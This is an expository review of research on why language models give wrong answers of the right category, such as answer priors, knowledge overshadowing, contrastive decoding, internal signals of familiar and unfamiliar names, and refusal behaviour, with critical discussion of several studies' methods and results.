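An answer prior is most harmful when it overrides a fact the model has learned. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with limited capacity favour frequent knowledge over rare facts. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue that the frequent facts actively interfere with the rare ones. In their example, the statement that Brand A's shoes are red appears in the training data 1,000 times as often as the statement that Brand B's shoes are blue. The model learns to continue "shoes are" with "red" regardless of the brand.

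A model might take this shortcut because ignoring the brand adds little to its loss. If it gives "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 for both brands, its average loss is only about 0.011 bits per sentence, and learning Brand B's colour could reduce its loss by no more than that. If the brands were equally common, ignoring the brand would result in a loss of 1 bit per sentence, almost 90 times as much. The pressure to learn the rare fact is therefore weak, although it never disappears.

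Liu and colleagues' remedy lowers the probability of common wrong answers while teaching the model the right ones. They had the model produce several likely answers to each question in a sample, then kept the 20 most frequent answers for each type of question. They paired each right answer with five wrong ones drawn at random from those 20. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, and combined this with ordinary next-token training on the right answers.

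The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two question sets. PopQA includes many questions about obscure subjects. The other set comes from Wikidata and is mostly about locations, industries, materials and colours.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, PopQA | Qwen3-8B, PopQA | Qwen3-4B, Wikidata | Qwen3-8B, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.1 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| DPO only | 9.7 | 13.1 | 33.8 | 38.5 |
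| Next-token training only | 30.0 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 31.5 |
| Both | 37.7 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 47.6 |

The combination worked best in every column, so the remedy is effective in some sense, but the evidence for the diagnosis is weaker. If common answers were hiding facts that the model had already learned, making those answers less likely should have revealed many of those facts. Instead, DPO alone reduced accuracy on PopQA. It did help on the Wikidata questions, perhaps because there are fewer plausible colours or materials than film directors, so ruling out the common wrong answers helps more. Even that improvement is not clear evidence for the diagnosis, because DPO also trains on the right answer. Liu and colleagues note that when the right answer starts with a very low probability, DPO tends to lower the probability of the rejected answer further without raising that of the right one.

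The choice of wrong answers mattered too. When the researchers drew them from the most popular tenth of answers in PopQA, accuracy was 24.8% for the smaller model and 35.5% for the larger, both worse than with next-token training alone. The successful version used wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. This fits the idea of an answer prior but leaves some doubt about where the prior comes from, because the frequencies in Qwen's training data are unknown and popularity in the test set was a poor proxy for the model's own tendencies.

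Most importantly, the researchers trained the models on PopQA questions and answers, then evaluated them on PopQA, and they describe no held-out questions. Their accuracy figures therefore show how well the models learned answers they had been given. A better test of the diagnosis would make the default answers less likely on some questions, then test the model on other questions about facts it had learned earlier but had not been trained on since. A rise in accuracy on those other questions would show that the defaults had been blocking the correct answers.

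Liu and colleagues offer one example as evidence of hidden knowledge. Asked what Yungay is the capital of, a model ranked the right answer, "Yungay Province", 29th, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. But that answer repeats the name in the question, so the model could have constructed it without knowing anything about Yungay.

Controlled training gives better evidence that frequency matters. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that when a prompt contains several conditions, models often satisfy the common ones and ignore the rest, an effect the paper calls knowledge overshadowing. When the researchers asked OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

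They then fine-tuned models on made-up facts, such as where an event happened, and made some answers 10 to 100 times as common as others. Their main measure is

relative hallucination rate = P(common answer | rare question) / P(common answer | common question)

The denominator is the model's accuracy on the common questions, so the ratio adjusts for how well the model learned them. For Llama-2-7B on the location questions, the ratio was 51% when the imbalance was 10:1 and 74% when it was 100:1. All of these errors were in the right category, because the common answer was also a place. Because the researchers set the imbalance themselves, this is direct evidence that frequency can cause a wrong entity to replace a right one, at least in fine-tuning.

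A follow-up paper proposed a mathematical law for the effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, write the rate as

R = α log(P / P_c)

where P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P_c are constants. Each doubling of the imbalance should therefore add the same amount to the rate. The figures for Llama-2-7B on locations fit this fairly well, at around 7 percentage points per doubling. The paper gives similar formulas for the length of the shared wording, compared with the words that distinguish the rare fact, and for the size of the model. When the researchers fitted the law to models trained on synthetic data and used it to predict the rates in fine-tuned models, the average relative error was 8%.

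The law cannot hold without limit, because the rate levels off near 100%. Llama-2-7B reached 100% on synthetic data at an imbalance of 100 to 1. The effect of model size is also less clear than the law implies. In the 2024 experiments, the average rate was 77% for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 82% for one with 2.8 billion, with little change in between. A larger model may overshadow more at a fixed imbalance and still recall more facts overall. Before any remedy was applied, Qwen3's accuracy on PopQA rose from 13% with 4 billion parameters to 19% with 14 billion.

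Overshadowing can also produce an answer from the wrong category. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model named Kim Jong Un, a politician. Here the country overshadowed the category word, "singer".

Some substitutes also come from the subject. DeepSeek-V3 attributed the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* to Kaplan, who is known for a different paper on scaling laws. The name probably came from a strong association with words in the title, since Kaplan is not an obvious default answer when a model is asked who wrote a paper. Removing only the default answers for a relation would not fix such an error.

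### Subtracting what the model would say about anyone

If the answer prior outranks a stored fact, it should be possible to measure the prior and subtract it. Several methods do this while the model is generating its answer, without further training. They run the prompt once with the subject and once without, and rank the answers by

score = log P(answer | subject, relation) − log P(answer | relation)

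This is a form of contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an athlete plays golf, but the model, given the athlete's name, assigns tennis a probability of 0.50 and golf 0.30. With the name hidden, it assigns tennis 0.60 and golf 0.10. The name makes tennis slightly less likely and golf three times as likely, so the method chooses golf.

For someone the model seems to know nothing about, such as Michael Batkin, the two sets of probabilities should be almost the same. The scores would all be close to zero, so small accidental differences would decide the answer. Subtraction can only uncover facts that the model has stored. When it corrects an error, this suggests that the model had some of the right information but the default answer outweighed it.

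Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, applied this idea mainly to BERT and similar models. When they hid the subject of "[blank] is affiliated with the [blank] religion", BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. It also answered "Christian" for Albanians, although the test's expected answer was "Muslim". An earlier paper, *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023), measured such preferences by the entropy of the answers with the subject hidden. It found stronger preferences with automatically optimised prompts than with handwritten ones.

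Xu and colleagues subtracted the final-layer vector for the prompt without its subject from the vector for the full prompt. This changed the answer about Albanians to "Muslim" and corrected the answer "midfielder" for the position of the hockey goaltender Vladislav Tretiak. They allowed only answers of the expected type, so any improvement had to come from choosing a better entity within that type.

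Overall, the method improved fact retrieval by up to 10 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by up to 16.7 points on test sets with an uneven mix of answers. In one such set, jazz is the answer to more than 70% of the questions about musical genre. A model that always gave its default answer for each relation would score 5% on this set with hand-written prompts and 16% with the most heavily optimised prompts, but less than 2% on a balanced set. Xu and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the method removing lucky guesses.

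That is a reasonable explanation if the purpose is to measure what a model knows, but the default is useful information for someone who wants correct answers. Subtracting it ranks answers by how much the subject raises their probability and ignores how common they are. Where jazz is the usual answer, this will turn some correct answers into errors. The results support the claim that defaults hide some stored facts, but they do not show that a model would work better without defaults.

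Zhang and colleagues use a similar subtraction in CoDA, their remedy for overshadowing. It hides parts of the prompt one at a time to find the part that has too little influence on the answer, and then boosts the answers that depend on that part. On questions about synthetic facts, the share of correct answers rose from 21% to 47% for Llama-2-7B and from 22% to 50% for Mistral-7B. These facts were random strings of tokens that the models could not have guessed from general knowledge, so the improvement is good evidence that the models had stored some facts that they did not produce without CoDA. But about half the answers were still wrong, and the method worked less well as the imbalance increased.

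One way to limit the damage is to leave good answers unchanged. *Accept or Repair* (2026) examined contrastive methods on questions with a supporting passage. The methods improved answers that the passage did not support, but made supported answers worse on ordinary passages. The paper's own procedure first checks whether the passage supports the answer and applies the subtraction only if it does not. Factual recall has no passage to check against, so the model would need some other sign that its first answer was a default.

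Subtraction can also improve accuracy without correcting the errors it targets. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tested contrastive methods on yes-or-no questions about what images contain. The model scored 85.5% without them and 85.9% with the best of them. Adding the same constant to the score for "yes" on every question raised accuracy to 86.9%, although a constant contains no information about any image. The contrastive methods seemed to help in the same way, by shifting the balance between "yes" and "no" rather than by removing errors specific to each image.

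Factual recall needs a slightly different control, because the answer prior for a relation is supposed to be the same for every subject. Researchers could replace the measured prior with a general penalty on common words, or with the prior from an unrelated relation that has the same kind of answer. If either worked as well as the measured prior, the improvement would show that the model overuses common answers, but not that its default for that relation had displaced the right answer.

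## Guessing and false association inside the model

When a model gets a fact wrong, the entity it names can come from a default answer for the relation or from an association with the subject. Either way, the answer is usually the right kind of thing, so its category does not reveal where the error came from, though the model's internal states might. Studies of open models suggest that right-category errors have at least two causes, but differ on which is more common.

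### Whether a wrong answer depends on the subject

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers by how much the subject influences them. An unassociated error hardly depends on the subject. The paper's example is "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned little. An associated error draws on something the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu because his name appears with Chicago so often. The paper also lists "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct completion, but he taught there and studied elsewhere, so a strong association can mislead people too.

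These examples are only illustrations. The data cover four relations (father, mother, spouse and date of birth), with prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The researchers chose relations with a single checkable answer that a model could not easily guess from the subject's name. They gave 12,293 prompts to the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and took each model's most likely continuation.

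To classify the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where

- P and Q are the output distributions before and after blocking;
- M is the average of P and Q;
- KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

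The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.80 to 0.10. If we treat all other answers as one, the divergence is about 0.40 bits. If blocking instead lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.10 to 0.08, the divergence is less than 0.001 bits.

The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated.

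| Answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, but the threshold is strict. Some correct answers must fall below their own average, so some unassociated errors may depend on the subject as much as many correct answers do.

Cheang and colleagues did not record whether the wrong answers were of the right kind. They explicitly prompted for a name or a date, so most errors in both groups were probably of the right kind. If the two groups differ internally, errors of the right kind do not all have the same cause.

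### How the two groups differ internally

In normal recall, a model builds up facts at the subject's name, attention carries them to the final token, and later layers turn them into an answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each of these steps at different layers. The output changed in much the same way for associated errors as for correct answers, but it changed much less for unassociated errors.

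They regard the results of disrupting the subject's vectors as independent support because they assigned the labels using only attention. But information at the subject's position can reach the final token only through attention, so both tests measure much the same dependence, and other comparisons are better evidence.

One of these is the length of the subject's vectors, which tends to be greater for names that were common in training. The vectors were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in the middle layers of Llama.

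Popularity is the evidence most independent of the labelling rule, because it is measured outside the model. The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, Llama gave 5% correct answers, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%, but unassociated errors were more common even in the most popular group.

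By layer 25, the states at the final token were also more alike within the unassociated errors, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 within the correct answers and within the associated errors. We would expect this if little information about the subject reached the final token, because its state would then mostly reflect the wording of the prompt, and there were only four wordings. The model also spread its probability over more possible answers in the unassociated errors. Both findings fit the earlier account of the pickleball answer, in which the relation selects a category and the subject adds almost nothing.

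The silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well two groups separate, runs from −1 to 1. For Llama, it was 0.40 between unassociated errors and correct answers, and 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers.

### Detection and refusal

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could tell each group of errors from correct answers. They trained probes on three kinds of internal signal and tried two simple scores, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

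| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| State at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the final token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| State at the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Checking whether several sampled answers agreed gave a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. A model tends to vary its answers when it is guessing but repeat the same one when it has a false association.

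Part of this gap comes from the way the researchers sorted the errors. Suppose the subject's influence takes whole-number values from 1 to 9, and that correct and wrong answers are both spread evenly over them. A detector that flags answers with low influence is useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. Labeling the wrong answers above 5, the average for correct answers, as associated and the rest as unassociated gives the same detector an AUROC of 0.72 on the unassociated errors and 0.22 on the associated ones, although the errors were all of one kind. Any detector that picks up the subject's influence, even indirectly, will benefit from this sorting to some extent.

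The sorting rule probably does not explain everything, because the groups also differ in popularity and in how their final states cluster. But the paper does not report how the divergences were distributed. Two separate peaks would suggest two kinds of error, while a smooth spread would suggest a single scale split by the threshold. Labeling errors without looking inside the model would also help. For a model with public training data, researchers could count how often each subject appears near the wrong answer, then test whether the internal states differ.

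Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to another 1,000. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about as often as it refused prompts it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

When trained on associated errors instead, the model still refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. Refusal training seems to need a feature that the errors share and correct answers lack. Guesses about unfamiliar people have such a feature, but false associations about familiar people apparently do not, or at least not one that the model could learn from 1,000 examples.

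### Missing knowledge and failed selection

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, also found two causes, but separated them differently, by checking whether the right answer was available at the subject's name, regardless of the model's output. Their prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset that expresses each fact in several fill-in-the-blank wordings. They tested Pythia, GPT-J and a chat-tuned Llama-2, each with 6 to 7 billion parameters.

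They converted each MLP layer's output at the last token of the name into scores for every token in the vocabulary. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% in at least one layer, they inferred that the model had retrieved the fact but failed to select it, which they call an answer extraction hallucination. If the right answer never ranked that high, they call the error a knowledge enrichment hallucination, meaning that the model retrieved too little about the subject.

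| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Too little knowledge retrieved | 22% | 30% | 67% |
| Right answer retrieved but not selected | 78% | 70% | 33% |

They tested the division with a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject's name until the model leaned more towards the right answer, then swapped individual states between the noisy run and the original one. When the model had retrieved too little, the outputs of lower MLP layers at the subject's name mattered most. When it had failed to select the answer, the outputs of upper attention layers at the final token mattered most.

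This supports the idea of two faults, but the noisy runs were a weaker comparison than they sound. The paper's main text describes them as runs in which the model preferred the right answer, but according to its appendix, the noise lowered the average log ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right one's from 11.7 to 2.3. If these are natural logarithms, the wrong answer was still about ten times as likely as the right one.

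The 1% rule is also lenient. Llama-2 has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the right answer passes if it ranks in the top 320 in any one layer. If ranks were random and independent across layers, a token would pass more than a quarter of the time. Real layers are not independent, but common answers such as "France" may rank fairly high for many subjects. Some errors in the extraction group could therefore be guesses by a model that never had the specific fact.

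This may help explain why the two studies disagree about which cause is more common. In Llama-3, 84% of errors hardly depended on the subject, by a strict standard for dependence. In Llama-2, 78% of errors came after the model had apparently retrieved the right answer, by a lenient standard for retrieval. The questions also differed. Many ParaRel questions ask for a country, language or continent. They have far fewer plausible answers than a question about the name of someone's father, so the right answer is more likely to rank near the top.

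The two divisions are also compatible in principle, because they ask different things about an error.

| | Right answer available at the subject's name | Right answer not available there |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer depends strongly on the subject | The model selects the wrong item from what it has stored | A false association fills a gap |
| Wrong answer hardly depends on the subject | The model has the fact but does not use it | The model guesses |

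No one seems to have sorted the same errors both ways, so the share in each cell is unknown. Yu and colleagues did measure how closely a subject was associated with each answer, by comparing the vectors the model starts with. The wrong answer was more closely associated with the subject than the right one, both where selection had failed (1.69 to 1.17) and where knowledge was missing (0.81 to 0.47). The measure is crude, but it suggests that some answers given without the relevant knowledge still depended a little on the subject's name.

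The studies also differ on confidence. Cheang's group found that probabilities were more spread out for guesses than for false associations. Yu and colleagues write that their models were less certain when knowledge was missing, but their table shows slightly more spread when selection had failed (an entropy of 4.76) than when knowledge was missing (4.54). Uncertainty may therefore be a less reliable sign of missing knowledge than the results from Cheang's group suggest.

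Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to make the right answer more likely in the MLP outputs and to favour it over the wrong answer in the attention outputs. On reworded versions of the training questions, Llama-2 answered 47.6% correctly, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The other two models scored about 9 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the researchers applied both repairs to every question, whichever fault had caused the error, so the result does not show that each fault needs its own repair.

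### When a guess is the wrong kind of thing

Yu and colleagues report that their models often gave nonsensical answers when they lacked the relevant knowledge, although a model that knows nothing about a subject should at least guess the right kind of thing if it falls back on the relation. Llama-2 completed "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April", when the expected answer was Ukraine. In another example, a model said that the Mountain City Four, a musical group, was formed in December.

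The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. "Formed in" can introduce a date as well as a place, so "April" is a reasonable kind of continuation, even though the dataset's target answer was a country. Cheang's prompts rule out this ambiguity by specifying "the name of the father" or "the birth date".

The scoring rule may have produced some nonsensical answers that the model would not have written by itself. Yu and colleagues counted only capitalised alphabetical tokens as possible answers and took the most likely of these. If the model's most likely next token was "1963" or "the", the rule excluded it, and the name of a month may have been the most likely token left.

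Instruction tuning is a weaker explanation. The published examples come from the chat-tuned Llama-2, and giving it bare sentences to complete may have made odd answers more likely. But the two base models in the study had larger shares of errors from missing knowledge. The paper gives no count of nonsensical answers for any of the three models, so it is unclear whether chat tuning made such answers more common.

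The dataset alone is unlikely to be responsible either. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested base versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia on ParaRel, putting an unrelated sentence before each question. They examined 500 likely answers that the added sentence had introduced, and 84% were of the right kind. Although errors prompted this way are not ordinary ones, they show that base models usually keep to the requested category on this dataset, even when the prompt contains unrelated text.

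The examples of missing knowledge from Yu and colleagues are also less odd as a group than the word "nonsensical" implies. Their table lists three, and in the two besides "April", the model answered with a place. It said that mantecadas, a Spanish pastry, came from Japan, and that the London jeweller Asprey had its headquarters in "New", presumably the start of "New York".

One of their examples of failed selection may not be an error. The dataset gives Germany as the birthplace of the novelist Vladimir Nabokov and counts "Russia" as wrong, but he was born in St Petersburg. Dataset mistakes, like incomplete answer lists, can make a correct answer look like a right-category error.

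The conflict with the plausible-guess account is therefore smaller than it first appears. Differences between models may still matter, since on the same prompts GPT-J lacked the relevant knowledge in 67% of its errors and Llama-2 in only 22%. One check would be to rerun the ambiguous prompts as "was formed in the country of" and let the models answer with any token. If models that lack knowledge of the subject then named countries, the ambiguous wording would explain why they had named months. If they still named months, missing knowledge about a subject would sometimes cause a model to get the category wrong as well.

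### Errors about facts the model can state

The extraction errors in these older models suggest that a model can have a fact and still give another answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for the same pattern in recent commercial models, where they could observe only the output. For each pair of similar scientists, they wrote a description that fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one out. One example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offers Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as choices. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity may lead a model to choose Einstein.

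For each of these 2,925 questions, the researchers separately asked the model about the decisive fact, once for each scientist. The table shows the results with reasoning off or at a low setting.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when it knew both facts | Wrong otherwise | Share of errors made while knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 2% | 19% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 8% | 35% | 58% |
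| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 19% | 40% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 34% | 41% | 55% |

In more than half of its errors, each model could state both relevant facts separately. Some of those separate answers may have been lucky guesses, which would inflate this share. But at these settings, the models got both facts wrong in at most 3.5% of errors.

Knowing the facts helped DeepSeek little unless it could also reason. Without reasoning, it was wrong 34% of the time when it knew both facts and 41% of the time when it didn't. With reasoning, those figures fell to 6% and 28%. A model that writes out its reasoning can recall each fact in turn and then compare them, while a model that answers immediately must do both in a single pass. This may be why DeepSeek, without reasoning, could know each fact separately and still answer wrongly.

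The models could generally handle the logic of the questions. When the researchers included profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors, and the worst was wrong 3.4% of the time. Difficulty with the word "not" therefore explains few of the errors. The models had trouble recalling the facts and applying them at the same time.

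Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcuts that were common in training. In their theory, the odds of the shortcut answer over the right one are roughly

odds = (frequency of the shortcut ÷ frequency of the right association) × (confidence in the shortcut answer ÷ confidence in the right answer)

where each confidence is the probability of an answer once the model has followed the association that leads to it. The derivation assumes that the details of the prompt do not change the balance between the two associations. If they do not, the more frequent association will naturally win. The formula is therefore better as a description of what happens when a model ignores the decisive fact than as an explanation of why it does so.

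The researchers could not measure these frequencies because the training data are not public. They also tested whether the models preferred famous names. With reasoning at a high setting, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 8% of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two and on 14% when that scientist was not. A general preference for famous people would have made the first figure higher than the second. Hu's group suggests that the shortcuts are narrower associations, such as one between a scientist and a particular award or institution.

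Every question offered two scientists, so almost every error was in the right category by design. The study therefore cannot show how often such errors occur when a model is free to name anyone. But it found that right-category errors are not always guesses made for lack of knowledge, and that they can be hard to detect. In Llama-3.1-8B, existing detectors without access to the profiles had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.66 on these questions.

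*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that suggests what such an association might look like inside a model. The prompt described Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist, but the model gave "Elon Musk" a much higher probability. The researchers converted the state at the answer position into its highest-scoring words at each layer. They also replaced words in the prompt to see which ones supported which concepts. By the final layer, concepts related to Musk dominated, apparently because details such as founding technology companies are strongly linked to him.

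The substitute is again the right kind of thing, a person, and it came from the description rather than from a default for the relation. But this is one example, and the shared first name may also have contributed.

Bhatia and colleagues also report a result across four small models, with 135 million to about 1 billion parameters. They used prompts in which a single cue settles the meaning, such as "river" for the word "bank". For each prompt, they calculated the share of the state's alignment that went to concepts consistent with the cue. In the final layer, this share had a correlation of −0.86 with the error rate. A strong correlation is unsurprising because the model computes its answer directly from the final state, so a state that points towards the wrong concepts will nearly always produce the wrong answer, whatever made it point that way.

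### Errors that rewording corrects

Another way to find out whether a model has a fact is to ask again in different words. Kim and colleagues use this test to divide confident errors into two kinds. They call errors that some variation corrects semantic illusions, a term from psychology. In the trick question behind the name, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and they often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Kim and colleagues call errors that no variation corrects confabulations, a clinical term for false statements that fill gaps in memory.

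When Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were told simply to answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once. The labels were fairly stable after about ten rewordings. They still depend on the wordings tried, because another wording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

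The test can also count a lucky guess as accessible knowledge. Suppose a model knows nothing about an athlete and has a 10% chance of naming the right sport each time. It then has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 96% chance in thirty. Real attempts are not independent, because different wordings often produce the same default, and many of the questions in this study had far more possible answers than there are sports. Even so, the models gave the right answer to a typical semantic illusion for only 13% to 17% of the thirty wordings. The test could exclude many lucky guesses by requiring the right answer to appear more often than the same answer does for similar subjects that the model does not know.

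Confabulations correspond only loosely to unassociated errors, and semantic illusions only loosely to failed selection. A false association, such as Chicago for Obama, could disappear when the question is reworded, which would make it a semantic illusion, or persist under every wording, which would make it a confabulation. Testing whether rewording corrects an error therefore does not show whether the wrong answer depended on the subject.

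When the researchers told the models they could say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the errors, and the share with some expression of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%. A question left the confabulation group if the model expressed uncertainty under just one of the variations, so the drop does not mean that the models reliably declined to answer. But for most questions that no rewording could correct, at least one prompt led the model to express doubt instead of naming something.

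## Why the model answers instead of declining

The models that Kim and colleagues tested expressed more doubt when they had permission to say "I don't know". This permission gave them no new facts, so the decision to answer must depend partly on something other than what a model can recall. The earlier formula, which split an answer's probability between the category and the entity, needs another factor for this decision:

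P(answer) = P(attempt) × P(category given attempt) × P(answer given category)

P(attempt) is the probability that the model tries to answer. Suppose an assistant attempts 5% of questions about unknown athletes, and the other two factors are 0.97 and 0.10, as in the earlier invented example. The probability of "pickleball" is then about 0.5%, compared with 9.7% for a model that always attempts an answer. Making the assistant more willing to answer would make it guess "pickleball" more often without giving it any more knowledge of the athlete. Neither this formula nor the shorter one can show that a model decides separately whether to answer. The evidence for that comes from features inside models that respond to whether a name is familiar.

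### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

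They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the model's state at the last token of each name, and gave every feature a separation score:

s = (share of unknown names on which the feature is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.85, the first rate minus the second. For features that detect known names, the score is the known rate minus the unknown rate. The researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. This favours a feature that works fairly well for all four types over one that works perfectly for players but fails for songs.

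The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the chosen feature for unknown names was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (a Beatles song). The feature for known names was active on the three real names.

The researchers steered the chat version of the model while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four entity types. Adding the known-name direction lowered them slightly, and in one example it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

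The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream's own vector, so the experiment shows that this direction can trigger a refusal, but not that it does so at its normal strength. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it was trained as an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning used a recognition signal the base model already had.

The same features affect recall. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to the name even when it was famous. This may be part of what happens when a base model completes a sentence about Michael Batkin. A base model has no trained refusal for the signal to trigger, so the signal would mainly reduce what the heads copy from the name, leaving the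 relation to determine the answer. This is an inference, because the study did not examine which wrong answers the models gave.

Recognising a name is different from being sure of an answer, and the researchers searched separately for features that predict errors. They tested an older chat model, Gemma 2B, only on questions that it had answered. Read just before the answer began, the best feature distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements such as one that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The model therefore gave some answers despite an internal sign of uncertainty, although an AUROC of 0.73 means that the sign was often misleading.

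### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how they interact. They asked the assistant, "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word", and built an attribution graph for the first token of its apology. The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant says it lacks information or when it questions the premise of a request.

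The features that lead the model to decline receive input directly from features that are active in almost any conversation between a person and the assistant, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also push the model toward declining. They too seem to be on by default, since a generic feature for first names helps to activate them.

Recognising a name turns this default off. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and Haiku said "Basketball". For Batkin, nothing inhibited the "can't answer" features, and they outweighed the features that promote the name of a sport. Artificially strengthening the known-answer features made Haiku name a random sport, because this inhibited the "can't answer" features without supplying any information about Batkin. The reverse intervention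 on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which may be as close as a one-word answer can come to declining.

The researchers also studied an error they had not induced. They asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not co-write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku declined.

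| Name in the question | Is the name familiar to the model? | Can it recall the fact? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Yes | Yes | Basketball |
| Michael Batkin | No | No | Declines |
| Josh Batson | No | Apparently not | Declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Apparently not | Names a paper by other people |

Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined. This is good evidence that recognising the name contributed to the error. It does not explain why Haiku chose that paper, although a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible guess for someone known to work on deep learning.

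Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be very strong, compared with the features' normal activity, to have interesting effects. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was also not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, although their account predicted that it would be.

### Why a familiar name is a poor test

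A model's familiarity with a person is the same for every question about them, even though it may know only some of the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can recall the answers to six of ten questions about a famous person and one of ten about an obscure person. If it answers whenever the name is familiar, it gets six questions about the famous person right and four wrong, and it declines all ten about the obscure person, including the one it could have answered. A stricter familiarity threshold could prevent the four errors only by also giving up the six right answers.

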